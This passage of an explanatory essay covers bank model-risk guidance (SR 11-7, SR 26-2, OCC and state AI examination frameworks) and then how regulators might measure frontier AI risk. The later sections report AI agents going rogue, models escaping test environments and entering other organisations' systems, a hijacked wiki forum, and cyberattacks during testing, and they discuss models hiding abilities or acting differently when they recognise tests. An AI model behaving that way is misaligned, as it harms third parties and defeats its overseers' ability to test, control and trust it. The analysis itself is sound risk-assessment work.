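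A supervisor can use the measure immediately, without waiting for outcomes. At JPMorgan, the ratio between the old and new models' estimates would have been 2 on the day of the switch. But the low ratios in calm periods can mislead supervisors, because that is when banks often build up the positions that later cause losses. UBS's models would probably have given similar risk estimates for its mortgage securities in 2006, since they relied on the same credit ratings.

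The ratio also depends on which models are compared. One absurd model inflates it, while a bank that picks three similar models will get a figure near 1. In the earlier operational risk example, the lognormal and Pareto curves would give a ratio of 4, but that figure excludes the thirteenfold uncertainty within the lognormal model alone.

*Risk Models-at-Risk* (Boucher, Daníelsson and colleagues, 2014) measures model risk from a model's past errors instead. If losses have exceeded the model's value-at-risk too often, the bank raises its estimates until past losses would have exceeded them only as often as expected. The size of that increase is the measure of model risk. Like back-testing, this works for daily trading losses but not for the AMA's 99.9% target.

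The Basel multiplier for trading models is a cruder version of the same idea, and it still affects capital. In the second quarter of 2025, JPMorgan's trading losses exceeded its value-at-risk twice, once by as much as 50%. That made six exceptions in nine months and raised the bank's multiplier above the minimum for the first time since 2022, according to the Risk.net article *Double VAR breach in Q2 adds $4.1bn to JP Morgan’s market RWAs*. The additional $4.1 billion of risk-weighted assets requires $328 million of capital at the 8% minimum. The penalty is small for JPMorgan, but it applied without any argument about whether the bank's validators were independent enough.

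European Union rules also require banks to estimate one narrow kind of model risk in money. When a bank uses a model to value something it cannot easily sell, it has to consider the values that other plausible models would give. It then estimates a price at which it is 90% confident it could sell, and deducts from its capital part of the gap between that price and the value in its accounts. This is possible because the models all estimate the value of the same thing in euros, which is not true of a bank's models in general.

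### Cost, paperwork and results

Banks complained that examiners had turned SR 11-7 into a checklist. Every model needed its own paperwork, and the definition of a model was broad enough to include many simple spreadsheets. McKinsey, which sells advice on managing model risk, estimated in 2017 that the number of models at large banks was growing by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, the number doubles every three to seven years, and validation work grows with it.

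US agencies accepted parts of the complaint. In April 2021 they issued a statement on the systems banks use to detect money laundering, where slow validation can delay updates meant to catch new kinds of crime. The agencies reminded banks that the guidance was not binding and that banks could adapt it to each system. In October 2025 the OCC told community banks that it did not require them to validate their models every year. The need for such reminders suggests that banks, examiners or both had been treating SR 11-7 as a binding rule.

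Supervisors could rightly reply that careful validation can catch the kind of mistake JPMorgan made. An independent rebuild of the spreadsheet would probably have exposed the faulty division in an afternoon. Written records also let an examiner reconstruct who changed an assumption, when and why. At SVB, the records clearly showed the change, but supervisors did not use them well.

The checklist complaint is therefore consistent with the failures at JPMorgan and SVB, because a bank can spend heavily on documenting hundreds of harmless models and still not stop a bad change to an important one. More documentation would have helped little at either bank. JPMorgan needed reviewers who could delay a model that senior managers were waiting for, and SVB needed supervisors who would object before they had built a complete case.

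No published study appears to show that SR 11-7 reduced banks' losses. The nearest evidence concerns supervision in general. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more of supervisors' time, with similar banks that get less because they rank lower in other districts. The banks that got more attention had less risky loans and more stable results, without growing more slowly or earning less. Supervisors' attention thus seems to reduce risk, but the study does not separate model risk guidance from everything else examiners do.

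The FDIC adopted SR 11-7 in 2017, six years after the other agencies, and applied it mainly to banks with at least $1 billion in assets. A researcher could test whether the guidance reduced losses from bad models by comparing banks on either side of that threshold before and after 2017, or by comparing FDIC-supervised banks with similar banks that the Federal Reserve and the OCC already supervised under the guidance. These losses would be hard to count, because banks usually record the damage from a bad credit model as bad loans.

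## 2026: New model risk guidance and generative AI in banks

On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which is 12 pages long, down from 21. The Federal Reserve attributed the changes to fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modelling. The agencies also withdrew their 2021 statement on systems that detect money laundering. The OCC sent the guidance to national banks in a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also rescinds a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and the model risk booklet in the OCC's handbook for examiners.

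### What changed from SR 11-7

SR 26-2 keeps the three parts of validation, the principle of effective challenge, the advice to check vendors' models and the concern that several models may fail together. It differs from SR 11-7 mainly on these points:

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that uses theories and assumptions to turn data into estimates | Only "complex" methods; simple arithmetic and rule-based software without such theories do not count |
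| Which banks | All banks, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Minor models | Less rigorous validation | The bank may simply list them and monitor them |
| Regular review | At least once a year | As often as the model's purpose, method and changes warrant |
| Independence | Separate reporting lines can help, but results matter more | Quality depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure" |
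| Board of directors | Approves policies and keeps model risk within its tolerance | No specific duties |
| Inventory of models | Banks should keep one | Keeping one is "common industry practice" |

The narrower definition addresses the complaint that examiners demanded paperwork for simple spreadsheets. JPMorgan's 2012 value-at-risk model would still count as a model because it applied statistical theory, though it ran on spreadsheets. But a bank might now argue that a spreadsheet that only prepares data for a model is simple arithmetic and so does not count, even though a faulty division helped to halve JPMorgan's reported risk.

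The FDIC had applied SR 11-7 mainly to banks with at least $1 billion in assets, so the threshold for the banks it supervises is now thirty times higher. A smaller bank may still find the guidance relevant if it relies heavily on complex models or does business outside traditional community banking. The new threshold would not have exempted Silicon Valley Bank, which had $71 billion in assets before its fastest growth.

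A bank now considers a model's materiality when deciding how closely to check it. Materiality depends on the model's purpose and on its exposure, meaning how much the bank's business decisions rest on the output. If a bank deems a model immaterial, it can limit itself to identifying the model, monitoring its performance and watching for conditions that could make it important. That makes sense for a bank with hundreds of harmless models, but the bank itself decides which ones are harmless, and the answer can depend on how it measures exposure. The agencies suggest portfolio size as a measure, which would make the model UBS used for its $50 billion of super senior CDOs highly material. If UBS had instead used the model's own estimate of the risk, the exposure would have looked negligible.

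Under SR 26-2, a bank may also use a model before validating it if it has "an urgent business need", provided it tells the people affected about the model's limitations and adds controls, such as limits on how the model is used. SR 11-7 made a similar allowance for models that a bank lacked the data to validate. An urgent need can itself be a warning sign, as in January 2012, when JPMorgan needed its new model because the bank had just exceeded its risk limit.

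The guidance on independence has changed mostly in emphasis, since SR 11-7 already called for judging independence by results. But the agencies no longer recommend linking reviewers' pay to the quality of their reviews, and they do not say who at the top of the bank must act on the findings. Follow-up was the weak point at UBS, where nobody appears to have acted on the internal auditors' warning.

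SR 26-2 also omits some of SR 11-7's most useful advice on models that nobody can test properly, including the recommendation to report a range instead of a single figure and the warnings about relying on conservative assumptions. It no longer lists damage to a bank's reputation among the harms from model risk. Its tone is also less demanding, since it mostly describes what "sound practice" involves, whereas SR 11-7 tells banks throughout what they "should" do.

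### What examiners can still criticise

The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They add in a footnote that they may still act on violations of law, or on "unsafe or unsound practices stemming from insufficient management of model risk". This changed little in law, because the Federal Reserve's 2021 rule already barred examiners from criticising a bank for departing from guidance. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) instead says that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. That would let an examiner cite a departure from the guidance as part of a larger case, but the word "alone" is not in the guidance that the FDIC issued jointly with the other two agencies.

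The footnote became weaker in November, when the OCC and FDIC rule on unsafe or unsound practices took effect. Unless a bank has broken the law, examiners at both agencies must now link an imprudent practice to material financial harm that has occurred or is reasonably expected.

An examiner could have met this test at Silicon Valley Bank in 2022, because the bank's deposit assumptions concealed a risk that could wipe out its equity. At JPMorgan, an examiner who discovered the faulty spreadsheet in January 2012 would have struggled to show that it threatened the finances of so large a bank, although the fault revealed serious weaknesses in its controls. The eventual loss of $6.2 billion was between 3% and 4% of shareholders' equity. The rule thus makes it hardest to object early at the biggest banks, which also use the most models.

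### Why the agencies left out generative AI

Generative AI systems produce text, images or computer code in response to a request. Agentic systems carry out tasks, such as moving money or changing records, with limited human direction. In another footnote to SR 26-2, the agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and exclude them from the guidance. They leave each bank to determine the right controls through its own risk management. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, including machine-learning systems that calculate credit scores from borrowers' records.

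Many uses of generative AI would have fallen outside the guidance even without the exclusion, because both SR 11-7 and SR 26-2 define a model as producing quantitative estimates, and a chatbot mostly produces text. But the exclusion also applies when the output is a number. If a bank has a language model read a loan application and estimate the probability of default, the estimate is used the same way as one from a conventional credit model. Both would have counted as models under SR 11-7, but only the conventional one does under SR 26-2.

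Generative systems strain the usual methods of validation, partly because validation starts from a model's purpose and these systems have no fixed one. *Model risk in the age of generative AI* (Xiao, 2026) describes banks racing to understand the risks of multi-purpose bots. An employee may use the same assistant to summarise a contract and to draft a credit memo, and testing it on the first task reveals little about how well it does the second. The bank can validate each use separately, but its staff can invent new uses faster than validators can test them.

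Outcomes analysis is also harder when a question has no single correct answer. If a credit model predicts that 200 of 10,000 borrowers will default and 300 do, the bank knows the forecast was too low. But two AI-generated letters to the same customer can both be acceptable and still differ in every sentence, so someone has to judge each one, and reviewers may disagree. Sensitivity analysis is harder too, because the same request can produce a different answer each time. A validator who rewords a question slightly and gets a new answer cannot tell from one attempt whether the rewording caused the change.

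Rare errors are hard to estimate from limited data, the same problem that made the operational risk models fail. Suppose a bank tests a customer service chatbot on 1,000 conversations and finds no serious errors. Even if the tests closely resemble real conversations, the bank can be 95% confident only that the true rate of serious errors is below about 0.3%. At a million conversations a year, that could mean up to about 3,000 serious errors. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the bank would need about 300,000 test conversations without a serious error.

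A bank can generate those conversations in days, whereas an operational risk modeller had to wait decades for enough losses. But most banks buy their generative AI from outside vendors, who may change the system at any time. After each major update, the bank would have to repeat its tests, and it may not know what changed. It can negotiate for advance notice or for the right to keep an older version for a while. Either would give it more time to test, but it would still have to do the same amount of testing.

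These difficulties are a good reason not to write detailed validation procedures that might be out of date within a year, but a weaker reason to exclude generative AI from the whole guidance. A bank can state what a system is for, record its known limitations and have an independent person challenge its use, however quickly the technology changes.

The OCC bulletin announced that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk, particularly banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Agencies use such requests to gather evidence from the industry and the public before deciding what to do. They do not appear to have published this one by early December 2026.

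Examiners did not wait for it, and by June they had begun asking banks about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). The same month, Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argued that banks must still address the risks even if the pace of progress makes definitive guidance impractical. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many of the problems themselves, especially those of agentic AI. It cites a finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. Few people had used such systems in 2021, so this growth is poor evidence of how much banks could lose.

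### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its own examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the US administration's new name for artificial intelligence in general, not a reference to machines that surpass human intelligence. The OCC explains in a footnote that the term covers the technologies that federal law previously called AI. The framework deals mainly with generative and agentic systems, because SR 26-2 already covers the rest.

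The OCC lists sixteen components of sound control, from data governance and privacy to testing and internal audit, and groups them under six headings that it calls pillars. An imaginary agent that pays suppliers' invoices shows what each pillar might involve in practice:

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Possible answer for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | It may pay approved suppliers but may not add new ones |
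| Risk | What happens if it goes wrong | The bank may be unable to recover a payment to a fraudster |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | An employee approves every payment above $2,000 |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who answers for it | The head of payments reviews unusual payments daily |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep working | Staff can switch the agent off and pay by hand |
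| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Auditors send the agent fake invoices after each update |

The OCC also offers an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. A bank may classify a use by its potential consequences, how much authority it transfers to the system, and how closely people oversee it. The sophistication of the technology matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps employees draft internal documents.

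For systems that act on their own, the OCC's criteria are a better guide to harm than SR 26-2, which takes nearly the opposite approach. SR 26-2 covers only complex methods and excludes most rule-based software, whatever that software is allowed to do. A drafting assistant that makes a mistake in one memo out of 20 may do no harm as long as staff check every memo. But an agent that misdirects only one payment in 10,000 and makes 5,000 payments a day will send money to the wrong place every two days on average.

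Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists further factors that a bank may weigh, such as whether it can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data are and which other systems depend on the result. The framework distinguishes a "human in the loop", who approves an action before it happens, from a "human on the loop", who watches the system and can step in. An employee who approves each invoice is in the loop, while one who monitors 5,000 payments a day is on the loop and may well miss a payment that should be stopped.

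On validation, the OCC accepts that some principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for generative AI, which weakens the case for excluding it from SR 26-2 altogether. A bank may adapt the scope and frequency of its checks to how fast a system changes, how much its answers vary and how much the bank relies on a vendor. The OCC also suggests that banks monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm, but it does not explain how a bank could estimate the frequency of events that have not yet happened.

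Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks do not have to set a separate limit on how much AI risk they will accept. The OCC reasons that AI creates or amplifies risks that banks already manage. An AI system that approves bad loans creates credit risk, and one that breaks consumer law creates compliance risk. This approach avoids the kind of classification arguments that the Basel grid caused. But it also spreads the harm from AI across several sets of records, just as losses from a faulty mortgage model are recorded among the bad loans, so a bank may never know how much it has lost because of its AI systems.

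The framework also does not imply that a bank must add up its AI risk. Not requiring a total is sensible, because calculating one would take another unreliable model. But a single bad update could disrupt several activities at once, since a bank might use one vendor's language model to answer customers, screen payments for fraud and write credit memos. SR 26-2 treats assessing such shared weaknesses as sound practice for conventional models. The OCC's framework addresses the problem only through factors such as interdependence between systems and reports on concentrations.

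The OCC's framework does not bind banks, and its wording is mostly "may" and "could". According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Many probably will, because it shows them what examiners may look at, as Morrison Foerster point out. The OCC plans to update the framework regularly. It prepared the text with the help of AI and says a human reviewed and approved it.

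### The state supervisors' guide

Seven weeks earlier, on 16 September 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the state supervisors' national association, had released its own guide for examiners. The guide covers state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial companies, according to the association's announcement, which Targeted News Service carried. PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) notes that the guide also covers the generative systems that SR 26-2 leaves out.

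Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the guide sets out questions examiners may ask, documents they may request and tiers of risk. An examiner who has never inspected a chatbot can therefore start from a list instead of inventing one. By November the states were making AI part of routine supervision and giving banks clearer expectations for documenting its use, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026).

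State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks by number, but that figure overstates the guide's reach because the largest banks, including JPMorgan Chase's main bank, are nationally chartered and supervised by the OCC. State banks also have a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. The OCC's framework does not apply to those two agencies' examiners, so a state bank could face detailed questions about its chatbot from one supervisor and very different ones from the other.

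### How early examiners may object

The state guide and the OCC's framework both give examiners better questions to ask about AI, but the standards for criticism determine whether examiners can act on a bad answer. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee have opposed those standards all year. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) in February, Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, and four other Democratic senators urged the OCC and the FDIC to withdraw the rule on unsafe or unsound practices, which was then still a proposal, arguing that it would limit action against banks that take excessive risks. Another letter on the committee's website criticises Bowman for announcing a 30% cut in the Federal Reserve's supervision staff while limiting examiners' tools.

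From June the critics also cited AI. A letter to the Treasury secretary, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), warns that models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos could help attackers find and exploit weaknesses in banks' software, at a time when the government has cut the number of examiners. In October Warren called on the regulators to scrap the policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks, warning that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

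Warren is mainly concerned with attacks on banks, whereas SR 26-2 and the OCC's framework deal with banks' own use of models and AI. The same limits on examiners' criticism apply in both areas. A bank that updates its software slowly or controls a payment agent poorly may go years without a loss, and the examiner has to show that material harm is likely enough to justify a formal demand.

State attorneys general also want stronger federal action. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts their position with that of the federal banking agencies, which excluded agentic AI from their guidance during the year.

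The agencies defend the changes as tailoring, arguing in SR 26-2 that a practice that suits one bank may be ineffective at another and that the same model can carry different risks at different banks. Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, wants examiners and banks to focus on material financial risks, according to The Paypers' *OCC revises bank enforcement and supervision policies*. Bowman similarly called in July for lighter regulation of low-risk AI uses (Campbell 2026, *Bowman*). Tailoring can also mean stricter treatment. Under the OCC's revised policy, a practice may lead to enforcement action against a large or complex bank but not against a community bank, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*.

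Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, noted in September that federal guidance had stopped short of setting rules for AI. But he argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) that examiners have tools they can use to make sure the systems operate safely. Federal supervisors have also been active. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, cite six people familiar with the matter who said banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

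Both sides can cite Silicon Valley Bank's failure. The bank had 31 open supervisory warnings, yet its managers did not deal with the most important problem, so fewer, better-chosen warnings might have worked better. But the Federal Reserve's review partly blamed the failure on requiring more proof from supervisors, and the 2026 standards require even more.

The agencies' case for tailoring is strongest when it means less paperwork for models that can do little harm, and much weaker when it means waiting for evidence of financial damage, especially with generative AI. Federal Reserve examiners now have to estimate likely harm. They can use years of loss records to do this for a fraud-prone business line, but they will have little more than test results and the bank's own account of its controls for an AI agent that was installed three months ago and has since been updated by its vendor.

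## 2023–2026: What AI regulators can measure

Under the AMA, a bank estimated its operational risk from its own losses, other banks' losses, scenarios and control factors. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, can supply some information of each kind. But the harms that worry regulators most, such as a pandemic started with an AI model's help or a model that escapes human control, have not happened, so a regulator has to infer how likely they are from lesser incidents, expert opinion and tests.

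### Incidents that developers report

An AI developer's list of incidents is the closest thing to a bank's loss records. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published six cases of its AI agents going rogue, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It also began a new internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most from May or June. The latest four involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of these "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

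Other developers have had similar incidents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported four cases in which a model got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta has also disclosed one, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

Voluntary incident lists have gaps. In early September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, which OpenAI had not disclosed (MacDonald (2026), in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). An AI developer, like a bank with losses, has a reason to hide incidents, which bring bad publicity and possibly lawsuits. A developer that looks hard for incidents and publishes them all will also appear more dangerous than one that does neither.

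A regulator also cannot turn 19 cases into a rate without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out. Severity is just as difficult to measure. A forged cheque has a value in euros, but an agent that breaks into a database and takes nothing may cause almost no financial loss while exposing a serious weakness. An AI regulator can hardly leave out such near misses, because they are its most relevant evidence.

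The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence of safety. Suppose five developers have each run frontier models for four years without one. If every developer-year carried the same independent risk, those 20 developer-years would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly risk above about 14% per developer. Even that high limit may not apply to the newest models, because they are much more capable than those of four years ago.

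### Public incident databases

Regulators can learn about other companies' losses from public collections such as the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, and the OECD's incident monitor. Both rely largely on news reports, so they are useful for harms that victims notice and journalists cover, such as fraud with cloned voices or wrongful arrests after a faulty face match. Misbehaviour by a model inside a developer's own network will appear only if the developer or a leaker discloses it.

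Banks' commercial databases had the same weakness, but banks could also pool confidential records through ORX. AI developers have no such shared loss database. Starting in 2027, California's emergency services office must publish anonymised summaries of the incident reports it receives, which may be a partial substitute. If the summaries leave out how each incident happened, readers will find it as hard to judge their relevance as banks did with ORX's records.

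### Scenarios and models of cyberattacks

Without a record of severe losses, an estimate has to come mainly from experts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) proposes dividing a harmful event into steps and asking experts how an AI model with a given test score would change each step. The paper notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses expert estimates of power plant risks, though nuclear engineers have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail.

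Suppose a cyberattack has five steps, and a criminal has a 50% chance of completing each. The attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If AI raises the chance at every step to 60%, the attack succeeds about 8% of the time, two and a half times as often. If instead one step is a bottleneck with a 10% chance, and AI raises only that step to 50%, the attack succeeds five times as often. A test of general hacking skill could fail to distinguish these two cases, so dividing the attack into steps helps evaluators decide what to test.

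*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), from the French non-profit SaferAI, applies this approach in full. It starts with the harm attackers would cause without AI, then uses AI models' scores on two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench, to estimate how AI changes the number of attacks, the choice of targets and the chance of success. A Bayesian network, a map of which quantities depend on which others, links the estimates. A computer repeatedly draws values from the network, much as AMA banks simulated years of losses. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), sets out the general method.

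The main output is the proportional increase in expected harm, which is an average. This is easier to estimate than the AMA's 99.9% quantile but less informative about catastrophes. Cybercrime is also the most promising area for such a model, because ordinary attacks happen every day and provide a baseline, while engineered pandemics have no comparable baseline.

Even for cyberattacks, uncertainty about expected harm builds up quickly. Suppose expected harm is the product of four quantities: the number of attackers, the attacks per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of four. If experts are too optimistic about all four, or too pessimistic about all four, it could be wrong by a factor of sixteen.

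The SaferAI researchers compared estimates from language models with estimates from human experts. Language models are inexpensive and can be queried repeatedly, which makes it practical to update a large risk model whenever a new AI system appears. But much of their information comes from the same literature the experts used, so agreement between the two may reflect a shared mistake.

### A trial with 153 novices

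Controlled experiments on whether AI helps people do dangerous work are rarer than expert opinion, but biology has one. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

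Participants worked alone in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a type of virus used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. They received safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and chose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had submitted them. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was success in growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

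| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate the researchers assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Success rate that experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual success rate | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

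Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI raises success at a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate uses more of the data than the main result, but they had not planned it in advance.

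The forecasts in the table offer a rare test of the expert judgement that risk models depend on. Experts and forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate. They overestimated how many people would succeed in each group, and the main result shows no sign of the benefit they expected, though it cannot rule one out. A regulator should be cautious about using expert estimates unchecked, although one trial does not discredit them.

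So few people succeeded that the trial was too small to detect an effect reliably. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. If only 1 novice in 1,000 could succeed without AI, the same chance of detecting a doubling would require about 23,500 people in each group. A severe harm that very few people can cause is therefore hard to study even by experiment, for much the same reason that banks could not estimate a 1-in-1,000 loss from their records.

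The trial also left out parts of a real attack. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project. This made success easier, but limited practice with AI may have made it harder. Participants had four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. The results apply to novices and not to trained biologists, who may be better at asking precise questions and spotting bad answers.

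### What the trial cannot show about later models

Most of the trial used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available to participants only about two weeks before the end. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, six months after the trial, and developers have since released several generations of more capable models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

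Studies of computer-based work suggest larger effects. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study from the same year in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on digital biology tasks as novices with only the internet. In Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues' *ABC-Bench* (2026), every AI agent tested beat the median human expert on all three tasks, which included designing DNA fragments and writing code for laboratory robots. In follow-up experiments, code from OpenAI's o4-mini ran a robot that assembled DNA correctly.

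Participants in the Boston trial could use o4-mini too, but they struggled with DNA assembly. The model could evidently provide more information than the novices managed to get from it or apply by hand. If robots take over more of the manual lab work, a trial of what novices can do by hand will become a poorer guide to the risk. Neither study shows that AI can already replace the practical skills an attacker would need.

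Developers cannot wait a year for a trial before each release, so they use quicker tests. In November 2026 the developer Reflection compared its new model, Beam, with an existing Chinese model, Kimi K3. Participants used one or the other to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, and assessors checked the plans for 14 elements that a workable protocol would need. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes, given the small sample and one extreme result, that neither model offers novices material help. The data cannot support that conclusion, because a small sample can miss a real effect and a comparison between two AI models would show no difference if both helped equally.

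### How a developer arrives at "low"

Developers combine such tests with their own judgement to rate a model's overall risk. Anthropic does so under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic published its most recent full assessment, the *Risk Report* (2026), in August. Part of it covers misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

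Anthropic builds the misalignment rating from eight claims, most of them expressed as verbal probabilities. It considers its models "unlikely" to be hiding strong abilities from testers, and "very unlikely" to have a severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. If such a misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Other claims cover misalignment that is already known or appears only in certain situations, and whether Anthropic has considered the right dangers.

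Suppose "very unlikely" means a 1% to 5% chance, and safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe fail 30% to 45% of the time. Multiplying the two gives a 0.3% to 2.3% chance that a model is severely misaligned and that the safeguards would not stop it. The risk of catastrophe would be lower, because the model would also have to be capable of causing one and attempt it. But two people who accept the whole argument could still reach estimates that differ by a factor of seven.

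Anthropic bases the "very unlikely" claim on four pieces of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately tried to train bad behaviour, an examination of the actual training process, and tests of the finished models. From each piece alone, Anthropic concludes only that hidden misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and it reaches the stronger conclusion by combining them.

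That is reasonable if the evidence is independent. If the chance of hidden misalignment starts at 50%, and each piece of evidence alone would lower it to 25%, four independent pieces would lower it to about 1%. If all four depended on the same mistaken assumption, the chance might stay near 25%. One such assumption might be that models behave the same whether or not they recognise a test. Anthropic says one limitation of its assessment is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

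Anthropic's risk rating rose from "very low" to "low" during 2026. In April Anthropic judged the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". In June Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its report on Claude Mythos 5, which had listed the alignment risk as "low" although the detailed assessment rated it "very low". In August it raised the rating to "low", which it attributes to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), these included cyberattacks that three of Anthropic's models carried out during internal testing. Anthropic kept the rating at "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November.

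Anthropic deserves credit for raising the rating in response to incidents. But an outsider cannot tell whether the step from "very low" to "low" means the estimated risk doubled or rose tenfold. Anthropic also changes the policy often, which makes ratings even harder to compare over time. It issued three versions in the ten weeks to 8 July 2026, and the August report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

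For biology, Anthropic asks whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with new ones, partly because it differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and had not overcome several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold. Comparing models this way is quick and sensible when they are similar, but any error in the earlier judgement carries over to the new one.

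A rating also depends on controls working as described. The August report disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for contractors for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges. Anthropic downgraded its February verdict as a result (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*). An auditor would have had to check where the filters were running to find this fault, because testing how well they block dangerous requests would not have revealed it.

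### Who checks the rating

The August report includes Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment. Such a review may catch mistakes in the argument, but it is not independent. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, carried out the outside reviews under terms that varied considerably.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but a reader has to take these powers into account. METR expected later reviews to have different terms.

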